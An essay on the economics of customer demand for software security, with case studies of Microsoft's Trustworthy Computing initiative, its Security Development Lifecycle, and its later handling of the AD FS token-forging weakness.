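# When customer demand for reliability has paid for safety work in software firms

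## How customer demand can pay for safety work

Software firms spend money on preventing harm because laws require it, courts award damages, attacks embarrass them, and some founders care about it. They may also do it to keep their customers, who want software that works, stays available and keeps intruders out. If the threat of losing customers is strong enough, a firm will pay for protective work out of self-interest. Otherwise, the work happens only if someone else applies pressure.

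Since 2001, Microsoft, web browser makers, cloud providers, the video-calling company Zoom and the security vendor CrowdStrike have faced customer demand for reliability, with uneven results. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, face it now. Their case is awkward because much of the harm people fear from AI would fall on those who aren't the labs' customers.

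Reliability, security and safety overlap, but the example of a navigation app shows how they differ. Reliability is how consistently a product does what its users expect, such as opening every morning and finding the way to work. Security is how well it withstands people who try to misuse it or break into it, such as a former partner who wants to read the user's location history. Safety work is spending meant to prevent harm to customers or others. It includes security work, but also the time engineers spend stopping the app from sending rush-hour traffic past a school gate. Drivers may never notice that improvement, which matters mostly to children who are not the app's customers.

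Customers learn how reliable a product is by using it, but security is harder to see. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, distinguishes a bug, where a program does not behave as designed, from a vulnerability, which is a way of abusing the program. A bug in a popular feature annoys someone within days, while a vulnerability can stay in the same product for years without bothering any customer.

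### From harm to budget

Customer demand can fund safety work only if the harm falls on customers, and they notice it and trace it to the product. They also need to be able to compare rival products on the problem that harmed them, and to switch. In software markets, each of these conditions regularly goes unmet.

Harm that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller is an externality. In early 2000, for example, attackers took over large numbers of badly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The computers' owners hardly suffered. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson credits the economist Hal Varian with the point that a user might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect her own machine, but is unlikely to spend even $1 to keep attackers from using it against Amazon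 or Microsoft. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram likened insecure computers to coal fires and proposed tradable vulnerability credits modelled on carbon credits. More competition among anti-virus vendors would not have helped, since buyers did not want to pay to protect other people's websites.

Even when customers are harmed, they may blame the wrong firm or nobody. A person whose card number is stolen rarely knows which of the dozens of companies that had it was breached, let alone whose software let the thief in.

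Comparing products is harder still when the seller knows the quality and the buyer cannot check it, which economists call information asymmetry. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates the problem with second-hand cars. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, in thousands of dollars. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of p, so nobody will pay p. Cutting the price drives out the best of the remaining cars, and the same problem recurs. As a result, no car sells at any price, although every sale would have left both sides better off.

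Anderson applied the argument to security products, illustrating it with simpler numbers. A market holds 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer $2,000, the owners of good cars withdraw, and the price falls to $1,000. Unlike used-car sellers, software vendors choose the quality of what they sell, so the same problem leads them to leave security work undone. A vendor that spends an extra year hardening its code cannot charge more for that work if a rival that skipped it advertises the same features and offers the same assurances.

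Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers, which makes it a market for "silver bullets" rather than lemons. The post cites a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. It concedes that the survey does not settle the matter. In either kind of market, buyers cannot pay extra for a better product because they cannot recognise it. But forcing sellers to disclose what they know helps only if they know something. Anderson and Moore, who think that many software markets do have aspects of a lemons market, put measurement first because they think these risks cannot be managed better until they are measured better.

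Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed buyers retaliate by buying less from that brand. Licensing and certification provide outside assurance of quality. In software, outside certification has a mixed record. Anderson compared the US government's old Orange Book scheme, in which the government evaluated products it meant to rely on itself, with the later Common Criteria, in which the vendor picks and pays the evaluator. This gave vendors an incentive to choose the evaluator who asked the fewest questions, and the scheme did not prove satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson worked on. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more hopeful that audits, insurance, purchasing standards and investors' checks can make AI risks visible to people with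 money at stake, though they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. The experience with the Common Criteria is a reason to check who hires the auditor in any such audit.

How easily customers can leave also matters. Switching cost is what a customer must give up or pay to move to a rival product. If moving to another supplier would cost a company $500 per employee in retraining and lost files, its current supplier can let the product get nearly $500 per employee worse before the company leaves. Anderson reports that network economists equate the value of a vendor's customer base with the total cost of those customers' switching. Jo adds that users who stay whatever happens weaken a dominant firm's incentive to invest in security.

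High switching costs also affect how a vendor behaves before it has any customers. When an early leader can lock in a market, speed matters more than quality, and Anderson thought the attitude he summed up as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational. The vendor of a new platform leaves out strict security because it would make work harder for the outside developers the platform needs. Buyers can add to the problem, because their managers often choose a product they know is second-rate from a big-name vendor, a choice that is easier to defend after a disaster.

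### Licences that exclude liability

Customers who cannot leave might still sue, but the usual software licence rules out many such claims. It is the reverse of Akerlof's guarantee, because the buyer carries the risk. According to The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*, US courts have since roughly the mid-1990s let software providers contract away responsibility for defects. The courts relied on the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of US sales law, which assumes that buyer and seller have about equal bargaining power. That assumption is false for someone clicking "I agree", but large buyers can get better terms. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. In these cases, customer demand moves the cost of failure back to the firm that can prevent it.

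The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further for products that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, bars contract terms that limit liability towards an injured person, and does not excuse a manufacturer whose product became dangerous because it lacked a safety update the manufacturer could have supplied. Any natural person who suffers covered damage can claim, whether or not they are a customer, so the directive addresses some externalities that customer demand never would. However, it covers only death and injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that is not used professionally. A company that loses a week's trading to a faulty update must still rely on its contract and other national law. Whether AI needs its own liability rules remains open. *Von der Leyen's centrist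 allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that centrist parties in the European Parliament were split over the question in October.

### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows how these conditions combine. A vendor knows of a flaw in its product. Fixing it would cost $10 million and prevent $100 million of harm, so the fix is clearly worthwhile for society. Customers bear 80% of the harm and notice half of their share, or $40 million. Each dollar of harm they notice costs the vendor 20 cents in revenue, because some customers leave and others demand discounts, though most complain and stay. Fixing the flaw would therefore save the vendor $8 million in revenue, which is less than the fix costs, so the vendor doesn't make it.

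Written out, the vendor makes the fix when

H × s × n × r > C

where H is the harm the fix prevents, s the share that falls on customers, n the share of that which they notice, r the revenue the vendor loses per dollar of noticed harm, and C the cost of the fix. (Treating lost revenue as lost profit is a fair shortcut for software, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make.) Here are a few variations, with H at $100 million and C at $10 million throughout.

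| Harm falling on customers | Share they notice | Revenue lost per noticed dollar | Vendor's gain from fixing | Does it fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | $0.20 | $8 million | No |
| 80% | 50% | $0.30 | $12 million | Yes |
| 80% | 70% | $0.20 | $11.2 million | Yes |
| 1% | 50% | $0.30 | $0.15 million | No |

When customers bear 80% of the harm, fixing the flaw is close to profitable for the vendor. A slightly more competitive market is enough to make the vendor fix it, and so is a public test that helps customers notice more of the harm. Two firms with similar products could therefore make opposite choices because one has better-informed buyers.

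If customers bear 1% of the harm and still notice half of their $1 million share, the vendor would have to lose $20 of revenue for every dollar of noticed harm before the fix paid for itself. Even if they noticed all of it, the figure would be $10. Customers sometimes punish a firm for harming other people, but rarely at ten or twenty times their own losses. Liability does not depend on who the victim is, so a rule that made the vendor pay 11 cents for each dollar of harm would add $11 million to every row of the table, and the vendor would make the fix in all of them.

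### Selling first and fixing later

The example treats the fix as a yes-or-no choice, but vendors can also delay it and repair the flaw after release with an update, called a patch. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a firm that weighs the gain from releasing buggy software early against the cost of repairing it afterwards. A kettle maker that sells ten times as many faulty kettles faces roughly ten times the repair bill, but a software firm writes the patch once and sends it to everyone at almost no extra cost. The gain from releasing early grows with the number of buyers, so a larger market gives the software firm a stronger incentive to ship a buggier product sooner and patch it later. In their model of physical goods, market size makes no difference to quality.

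In their model, a software monopolist releases a product with fewer bugs than would be best for society, but releases it too late, presumably because it collects only part of the value that users would get from having the product earlier. In a working version of the paper, Arora and colleagues (2003) added a second firm and found that the firm offering customers more value enters earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and compensates by investing more in patches. August and Niculescu (2013) point to another benefit of early release, which is that error reports from customers' machines make bugs cheaper to find.

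On this account, a buggy first version can be what customers want, and demand for reliability pays for repair more readily than for prevention. That tradeoff is reasonable for a misaligned menu but worse for a vulnerability, because a patch fixes the program without helping people whose data has already leaked. The tradeoff also doesn't bind people who never agreed to it.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that vendors' shares lost an average of about 0.6% of their value across 147 announcements of flaws in their software. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe, when no patch was ready, when the vendor was small and when it had strong competition. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.6% is $60 million, six times the cost of the hypothetical fix above. Larger losses under strong competition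 are what one would expect if investors were worried about customers leaving. Larger losses without a patch fit the sell-first model, in which a vendor earns forgiveness by repairing flaws quickly.

Share prices are still an indirect measure, because they reflect repair costs and anything else investors fear as well as lost sales. The penalty also comes only when a flaw is announced, so a vendor can avoid it by writing better code or by not disclosing flaws.

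### Telling customer demand from other pressures

When a firm improves its security, regulators, courts and attackers have often been pressing it as well as customers, though the firm will usually say that it listened to its customers. The most useful cases are therefore those where only one pressure differs. Anderson describes one from banking. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. US banks suffered much less fraud than the European banks, and they spent less on security but spent it more effectively. Customers in all these countries presumably wanted safe cash machines, so the difference in liability mainly explains the better American protection, allowing for other differences between the countries' banks.

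Dates also help show whether a law or a customer prompted the work. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act introduced reporting duties on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A vendor that set up a round-the-clock reporting desk in the summer of 2026 was probably preparing for the law, while one that did so years earlier, after a bank made it a condition of a contract, was responding to a customer.

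The best evidence of customer demand is a documented action by a buyer, such as a contract clause, a cancelled order or a purchasing freeze, followed by spending on the problem the buyer complained about. Governments both buy software and regulate it, so their pressure counts as customer demand only when they act as buyers, for example by refusing to renew a contract rather than issuing a fine. Much of the demand for security begins with an attack. Customer demand paid for the repair if the attack frightened customers and they put pressure on the vendor, but not if the vendor was only protecting its own source code or money, because it would have done that work anyway.

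Founders' convictions are the hardest influence to isolate. Safety work is hard to explain without them when it begins before any customer asks for it, loses the firm sales, and protects people who aren't its customers. If the work only began before customers asked, the firm may just have made a good guess about what they would want the next year.

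## Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing push, 2002 to 2008

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped writing new code for Windows for about two months so that thousands of engineers could look for vulnerabilities. The pause was part of an initiative called Trustworthy Computing, which went on to change how the company developed nearly all its products. Microsoft did this even though it seemed to have little to fear from unhappy customers. Most of the world's personal computers ran Windows in 2001, and few companies could have switched without retraining their staff and replacing much of their other software.

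### The worms of 2001

In July 2001 a worm (a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself) called Code Red began attacking Internet Information Services (IIS), the Microsoft program that many companies used to run their websites. Within two weeks it had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. It arrived as an email that looked empty, searched for vulnerable IIS servers, and altered the web pages on infected machines to reach their visitors, according to CERT (2001), a centre that publishes warnings about computer attacks.

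Within days, the research firm Gartner told companies that had suffered from both worms to immediately look for alternatives to IIS, such as the free program Apache. It also advised them to hold off on products that relied on IIS until Microsoft had completely rewritten IIS. The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001) noted that company boards took Gartner's advice very seriously. Much of Gartner's reasoning was about money. Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001) reported that patches for IIS came out "almost weekly", and installing them made the program more expensive to own than its price suggested.

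In eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, a Microsoft spokesman called Gartner's advice against using IIS extreme and said that companies with all the recommended patches had escaped Nimda. That may have been true, but Gartner was complaining about the expense of installing all those patches. eWeek's *Windows Not Trustworthy* later estimated that testing and installing the 72 patches Microsoft issued in 2002 would cost about $3,300 per server, or more than $300,000 for a company with 100 servers. Frequent patching therefore made poor security much easier for customers to notice, because they could see the bill even though they couldn't see the vulnerabilities.

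Large buyers were also calculating what insecure software cost them. Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001) reported that in October 2001 John Gilligan, then deputy chief information officer of the US Air Force, urged government agencies to demand more secure software and be willing to pay for it. He became chief information officer in November, with a technology budget of $6 billion a year. Acohido (2002), in *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft*, reported that Gilligan had told senior executives at Microsoft, the Air Force's largest supplier, that he was raising his expectations. "Those who give us better solutions, that's where we're going to put our business," he said. According to Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010), Gilligan found in 2002 that the Air Force was spending more on cleaning up after flaws in Microsoft's software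 than on buying it.

### Gates's memo

Microsoft also needed customers to trust it more because it was staking its future on .NET, a set of tools and services for doing business over the internet. The worms had just shown that its software could be attacked online. On 15 January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, sent all employees a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Unless .NET was trustworthy, Gates wrote, "people simply won't be willing -- or able" to use the company's other work. He added that when engineers had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security".

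Microsoft had begun some of this work before the worms struck. Craig Mundie, the executive who championed the initiative, said in his speech *Trustworthy Computing* (2002) that the company had decided in May 2001 to hold a conference on the subject. That was two months before Code Red. A small team was also helping product groups write safer code.

Microsoft's security effort grew quickly after the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001. Cherry (2001) reported in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* that the Windows division reviewed its security programmes and held conference calls with important customers in late September and early October. Later in October, the .NET group paused development to train its engineers and look for flaws. Michael Howard, who ran much of that training, recalled in Microsoft's twentieth-anniversary account that the worms had led some customers to rethink their use of IIS. In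 *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) counted the January 2002 memo as the third security initiative in a year and the first to cover every product group.

Customer demand probably turned a modest engineering effort into a company-wide one, though embarrassment also contributed. In *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, Thurrott (2002) traced the initiative to Microsoft group vice president Jim Allchin's reaction to an embarrassing flaw that became known in late 2001.

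### Two months without new code

In February 2002 the Windows division stopped developing the server system it later sold as Windows Server 2003. Engineers took a course based on *Writing Secure Code*, a book by Howard and his colleague David LeBlanc. According to *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002), program managers then reviewed the specifications for their features, developers reread their code, and testers checked their test plans for gaps in security.

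Gates told customers in July that more than 8,500 engineers had taken part in the stand-down. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* reported that he had expected it to last 30 days, but that it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. Thurrott put its length at 10 to 12 weeks.

Dividing $100 million by 8,500 engineers gives about $12,000 each, or roughly two months' pay, so the $100 million probably leaves out whatever Microsoft lost by finishing the product later. The company could easily afford the expense. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, noted that Microsoft had just reported a quarterly profit of more than $1.5 billion. The continuing cost may have been larger. Mundie said in November that almost every major product group had held a similar stand-down that year, and that security now took up as much as 40% of research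 and development spending in some groups.

Microsoft's customers had been demanding security while resisting some of the changes it required. Mundie recalled that corporate IT managers used to praise new security features and then ask the company to turn them off, because they might stop existing programs from working. The managers promised to repair those programs and turn the features on later, but never did. Microsoft now decided to ship safer settings even if this sometimes broke customers' programs.

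### The Security Development Lifecycle

During the stand-down, Microsoft did in a few weeks the kind of work that should run through a product's whole development. It gradually turned that work into a permanent routine, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which it launched in July 2004 according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) and Howard's *How Do They Do It?* explain the steps. Suppose a team is writing the part of an email program that displays pictures.

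The engineers started with a security course and took a refresher every year. Universities mostly taught how security features such as encryption worked, so new graduates seldom knew how to make ordinary features resist attack. A central security team, separate from the group making the product, assigned the engineers an adviser.

While designing the program, the engineers build a threat model. They list what an attacker might want, such as the user's address book, and how an attacker could reach it, such as by sending a picture. They work out what could go wrong (a malformed picture might make the program run hidden commands), how likely that is, and how to prevent it. They also look for features to turn off by default, such as support for an old picture format that hardly anyone uses.

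The SDL bans certain standard functions from new code. One of them, strcpy, copies text into a reserved stretch of memory without checking that it fits. Text that is too long spills into the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the excess carefully may be able to take control of the program. The approved replacement checks the size of the space first. Scanning tools search the code for this and other common mistakes, and engineers must fix the security problems they find.

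Next, the engineers fuzz the program, which means they corrupt valid picture files and feed them to it. They might swap random bytes or make a number in a file far too large. If the program crashes, they may have found a vulnerability before an attacker does.

Once the program is complete enough for outside users to test, the whole team holds a security push like the one in 2002. It rechecks the riskiest code, including code that nobody has changed for years. Two to six months before the product is finished, the central team does a Final Security Review. It asks what the engineers fuzzed, rechecks bugs they dismissed as harmless, and checks whether flaws in similar software also affect this program. It also tries to break into major products, sometimes with help from outside specialists.

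Microsoft would not release software covered by the SDL without this review, which ended in a decision to ship the product or rework parts of it. According to Lipner and Howard, the review also gave top management a picture of the risks, so it was more than a pass-or-fail test. It could presumably hold up a release only if executives would accept the delay. After release, staff investigated the cause of each reported vulnerability, and Microsoft revised the SDL's rules every six months.

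The rules applied to software that organisations would use, that handled personal information or that connected to a network. Howard told Naraine (*Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, 2005) that they covered about 90% of the company's products. Offline games for very young children were among the exceptions.

The security team thought threat modelling was the most valuable step, partly because it stopped engineers from creating some vulnerabilities. Customers could not directly observe this prevention. They could reward Microsoft when they had fewer patches to install, but they had to let the company work out how to reduce the number.

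### Blaster, missed sales and Service Pack 2

The new methods did little for computers already running older software. Mundie estimated that Windows had about 400 million active users in late 2002, with only a small share on the newest versions. The Slammer worm clogged internet traffic in January 2003, and the Blaster worm disrupted hundreds of thousands of computers that August. Gates's March 2004 progress report, reposted in concat's *Executive E-Mail* (2004), also listed Sobig and Mydoom among recent epidemics.

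Forrester, a research firm, found that Microsoft had released patches an average of 305 days before nine high-profile attacks. Many companies hadn't installed them because they lacked the time or feared that a patch would break something. A vendor that fixes flaws after selling its software relies on customers to install the fixes.

After Blaster, Microsoft could see the effect of poor security in its accounts. Companies that sign multi-year licences usually pay for the first year in advance, and Microsoft records the money as unearned revenue until it has provided the year's service. In the quarter ending September 2003, unearned revenue fell by $768 million. The company had expected a fall of $300 million, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Unearned Revenue Drops in Q1'04* (2003). The unexpected $468 million was more than four times the stated cost of the stand-down.

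Some of that shortfall had other causes. Microsoft's finance chief, John Connors, admitted that its forecast had been too optimistic. He also said that salespeople had been too busy helping customers with security to close deals, according to CRN's *Security Flaws Emerge As Business Shortcoming For Microsoft*. Contracts delayed by busy salespeople are much less worrying than customers who leave. But Directions on Microsoft (2003) reported that some customers had hesitated to sign multi-year licences because of security. The loss was large enough for managers to notice, but profit that quarter was still 28% higher than a year earlier, according to La Monica (2003) in *Microsoft beats the Street*.

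In autumn 2003 Microsoft announced Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free security update for its desktop system, and moved many developers to it from Longhorn, the next version of Windows. The update turned on a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from the network. Datamation's *Stakes Are High for Vista Security* noted that Windows already had a firewall, but most users didn't know about it because it was off by default. Service Pack 2 also protected memory against some attacks, made email and web browsing safer, and put the controls for the firewall, patches and anti-virus software in one place.

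Windows XP Service Pack 2 changed so much that Microsoft could have sold it as a new version of Windows, according to *Programming Windows*, a history of the system. Microsoft instead released it on 6 August 2004 as a free update, which would reach customers who didn't plan to buy an upgrade, including many whose computers might otherwise spread the next worm.

The first test version of Longhorn slipped from mid-2004 to early 2005. A Microsoft manager told IT World Canada that moving developers to Service Pack 2 had caused the delay, but that the long-term effect would be small. Longhorn was already behind schedule, so Service Pack 2 explains only part of its lateness. Years later, Mundie also blamed the focus on Windows security for distracting Microsoft from mobile phones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Blames Smartphone Push Delay on Cyber Crime*. Executives have an obvious reason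 to prefer that explanation for losing to Apple, but security work did take engineers who could have built something else.

### What the bulletin counts show

Microsoft issued a security bulletin when it released a patch for a vulnerability. In spring 2004 it published before-and-after counts of these bulletins for its Windows server system, its database program SQL Server and its email server Exchange. The Windows counts include only bulletins that Microsoft rated critical or important.

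| Product | Length of each period | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server compared with Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days after release | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months | 7 | 1 |

The Windows row shows a fall of nearly 80%. Naraine later reported 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of about 60%, but did not give the period. Howard estimated that following the SDL cut security defects by 50% to 60%. Microsoft's total for all products fell more slowly, from 72 bulletins in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, partly because it was still supporting so much older software.

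These are Microsoft's own figures, and the company had some discretion over them. It had used a different severity scale when it released Windows 2000, so it re-rated the old bulletins. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) answered critics by explaining that the company had applied the same rules to both products. That method is reasonable, but outsiders would have trusted independent ratings more. A bulletin can also cover more than one vulnerability, so the bulletin count is only a rough guide to the number of flaws.

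Bulletins also leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, and fewer people may look for flaws in a new system with few users than in an old, widely used one. The count is also a poor measure of harm, since a worm can spread through a single vulnerability if enough computers are unpatched. Lipner and Howard acknowledged that their samples were small and that it was too early for conclusive claims.

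The record of IIS, Microsoft's web server, is more persuasive. Microsoft left it switched off by default in Windows Server 2003 (Howard, 2003, *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003*). In its first two years, the new version had one security bulletin, for an optional component. IIS was still exposed to the internet and well known to attackers, so a lack of interest on their part is a less convincing explanation. Gartner had told customers to leave IIS two years before the release, and Apache was a free alternative.

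### How Schneier's demands held up

The security specialist Bruce Schneier was wary of the memo. A week after Gates sent it, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) listed measurable changes under seven headings, so that outsiders could judge whether Microsoft meant what it said. The changes included keeping data separate from program code, installing only the features people needed, recording more of what Windows did, publishing technical designs in advance, and rewarding independent researchers who found flaws.

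Microsoft met the request for safer defaults quite well on servers and, with Service Pack 2, made progress on the desktop. In October 2003, Schneier said in eWeek's *Microsoft Must Steer Longhorn in New Direction* that improving security "out of the box" was still the most important task. The company was slower to reward researchers. It invited them to its first BlueHat conference in 2005 and began paying rewards in 2011, nine years after Schneier asked. By early 2022 it had paid more than $40 million.

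Microsoft did not follow some of Schneier's other advice. It kept the Registry, the database of Windows settings that he found too opaque. It let more governments and universities read its source code under licence but, as he had predicted, did not publish it. Schneier also wanted Microsoft to drop its plans for automatic updates until it could make them secure and reliable, but later in 2002 it offered fully automatic installation to home users and small businesses. Forrester's finding about patches that sat unused for 305 days suggests that Microsoft was right to hurry, though Schneier's worry about faulty updates was fair.

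Microsoft kept more of its promises than Schneier might have feared. His scepticism was most justified as a caution about evidence, because most of the numbers that show this came from Microsoft.

### Why a dominant firm listened

Customer complaints alone had not been enough to move Microsoft, but by 2002 the company had more to lose. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that customers had been complaining loudly for quite some time and that he was surprised Microsoft was only now "hearing" them.

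Microsoft did not dominate every market it cared about. Customers could run Apache on their web servers, and the free operating system Linux was becoming a serious choice for other servers. Server software brought in nearly a quarter of Microsoft's sales in autumn 2003. Boscov's, an American department-store chain, was then moving many of its servers to Linux. Its chief information officer told CRN that cost was by far the biggest reason, but that cleaning up after the Nimda worm had taken about $50,000 of staff time and left "a bad taste in our mouth". Security problems probably didn't drive many customers away by themselves, but they made a cheaper rival more attractive to customers who were already considering a switch.

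On desktops, Microsoft competed mainly with the copies of Windows its customers already had. Mundie explained that the company traditionally got paid again only when it offered enough new features to sell an upgrade. That encouraged it to add features quickly, including many that few people used and that attackers could exploit. It also meant that even customers who were supposedly locked in could punish Microsoft by keeping the old version longer. The Gartner analyst John Pescatore warned that worried companies might upgrade every fourth year instead of every third, which would reduce their average annual payments by a quarter.

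Better security could make those sales happen sooner. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey* (2004) found that 16% of companies gave it as their main reason for moving to Windows Server 2003. It could also help Microsoft sell in markets where it was weak. Asked why trustworthy computing had taken 25 years to become a priority, Mundie answered, "Because customers wouldn't pay for it until recently." According to Information Security News, he called this answer flippant but added that Microsoft had only begun trying to sell to banks and similar customers in the previous ten years.

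Most customers stayed with Microsoft despite their security concerns. Reuters' *Do you trust Microsoft?* (2003) described a Forrester survey of 35 security experts at large companies, in which 77% said security was a top concern with Windows but 89% used it for sensitive work. The Air Force threatened to take its business elsewhere and considered open-source software, but decided that switching would cost too much, according to TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004).

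The Air Force got a good deal by staying with Microsoft. It combined its Microsoft contracts into one agreement covering about 525,000 computers. It expected the agreement to save $100 million, although Gilligan told Lopez, in *New agreement will strengthen network security*, that security was the main reason for it. Microsoft agreed to supply Windows preconfigured with safer settings, and its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, took part personally. Gilligan said, in Schneier on Security's *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*, that Ballmer did this for about half a dozen clients. Small customers, such as a dentist with three computers, could not have negotiated such attention, but they benefited when large buyers pushed Microsoft to write safer code, because Microsoft sold much the same code to everyone.

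Microsoft also had reasons besides customer demand to improve security and reliability. Mundie said in 2002 that regulation could slow the whole industry if governments decided computers weren't reliable or secure enough. Gates's memo also mentioned the attacks of 11 September and the need to protect critical infrastructure. It is hard to say how much Microsoft would have spent under only one of these pressures. Customer demand best explains the early attention to IIS and .NET, where buyers had a choice, and it probably made Service Pack 2 more urgent after the missed sales of 2003.

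Customer demand did much less to reduce the risks of so many people using the same software. In September 2003 a group of security experts argued that the dominance of Windows made the world's computers more vulnerable to attack (Fisher, 2003, *Windows Dominance a Hindrance to Security*). A company that uses Windows because its suppliers do can exchange files easily and hire staff who already know the system, while most of the added risk of a worldwide epidemic falls on others. The Air Force's agreement increased this kind of risk in one respect, by giving its computers the same settings, and TaoSecurity asked whether the benefits outweighed the danger of a worm designed to attack them all. More variety would have reduced that danger, but Microsoft had no reason to offer it because it would have meant fewer copies of Windows.

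## Microsoft's cloud security after 2014

In September 2014 Microsoft broke up Trustworthy Computing, the group that had led the security work Bill Gates ordered in 2002. The company cut 2,100 jobs that month, including some in the group. MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff* reported that the remaining engineers moved to the Cloud and Enterprise division and the policy staff moved to Legal and Corporate Affairs.

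Scott Charney, who ran the group, denied that Microsoft was losing interest in security. In a post for Microsoft (2014), he wrote that he had designed the changes himself. He argued that the old routines suited boxed products released every three years, whereas engineers now changed cloud services all the time. His team kept company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle.

Charney had a reasonable case, since security staff who work beside engineers can catch mistakes earlier. But security teams find it harder to delay a release when they belong to the division that wants to ship it, and the cloud division was in a great hurry. Satya Nadella, who became chief executive in 2014, had staked Microsoft's future on its cloud business, Azure, which lagged far behind Amazon's.

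Former employees described the effects to the news outlet ProPublica, which published an investigation of Microsoft's security in June 2024. Product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features. Nate Warfield worked from 2016 at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. He said people in Azure won promotions for new features and never for fixing "a bunch of security bugs". The center had too few staff for the hundreds or even thousands of reports it received each month. Dustin Childs, who had also worked there, said this trained people to look for a way to "won't fix". These former employees remembered the center losing influence gradually after the 2002 memo, so the break-up may have been as much a result of the change as a cause.

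### A sign-in weakness and a Pentagon contract

Andrew Harris worked on a Microsoft team that helped sensitive customers after break-ins. While investigating an attack on a technology company in 2016, he began to suspect Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft program that lets employees sign in once to open nearly everything they use at work, including cloud programs.

AD FS usually runs on the employer's own server. When an employee signs in, it issues a token identifying the employee and signs the token with a secret key. Cloud services check the signature and admit whoever holds the token. Harris found that an attacker who had already broken into the employer's network could copy the key and then forge tokens in anyone's name, including the most powerful administrator's. The attacker's sign-in would look normal to the cloud service. A colleague later showed him that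 a forged token also got past extra checks such as codes sent by text message.

The Security Response Center declined to act. Its staff argued that the attacker would first have to break into the customer's server, and that this server was the "security boundary". The argument had some merit, because an attacker who controls a company's main servers can already do a lot of damage. But Microsoft was selling the cloud as a safer place for data than those servers.

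Harris then asked the team managing sign-in products to tell customers to turn off single sign-on until Microsoft had a permanent fix. He told ProPublica that a product manager, Mark Morowczynski, objected that a public warning would alert attackers and that the change would annoy the US government. Federal employees signed in with smart cards and could not use them to open cloud services without the feature. Microsoft was hoping to win a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars, and the change might also remove an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign in twice. Harris recalled Morowczynski calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

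Outsiders soon found the same weakness. In 2017 the security firm CyberArk publicly described it, demonstrated how an attack would work, and named it Golden SAML after the computer language used in the tokens. In 2019 researchers from another firm, Mandiant, released tools for carrying out the attack. Harris kept pressing for a warning and left Microsoft in August 2020 without getting one.

Four months later, one of the largest cyberattacks in American history became public. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many organisations used to manage their networks. Once inside a network, they could forge tokens to reach email and files in the cloud. Their victims included the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off single sign-on in AD FS, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

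Harris has reason to be hard on Microsoft, since he resented the decision and now works for CrowdStrike, a competitor. But three former colleagues remembered his complaints from the time, and Microsoft did not dispute the details. It said its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". CyberArk's experience partly supports this. When it described the weakness to about ten researchers from various companies before publishing, they were dismissive.

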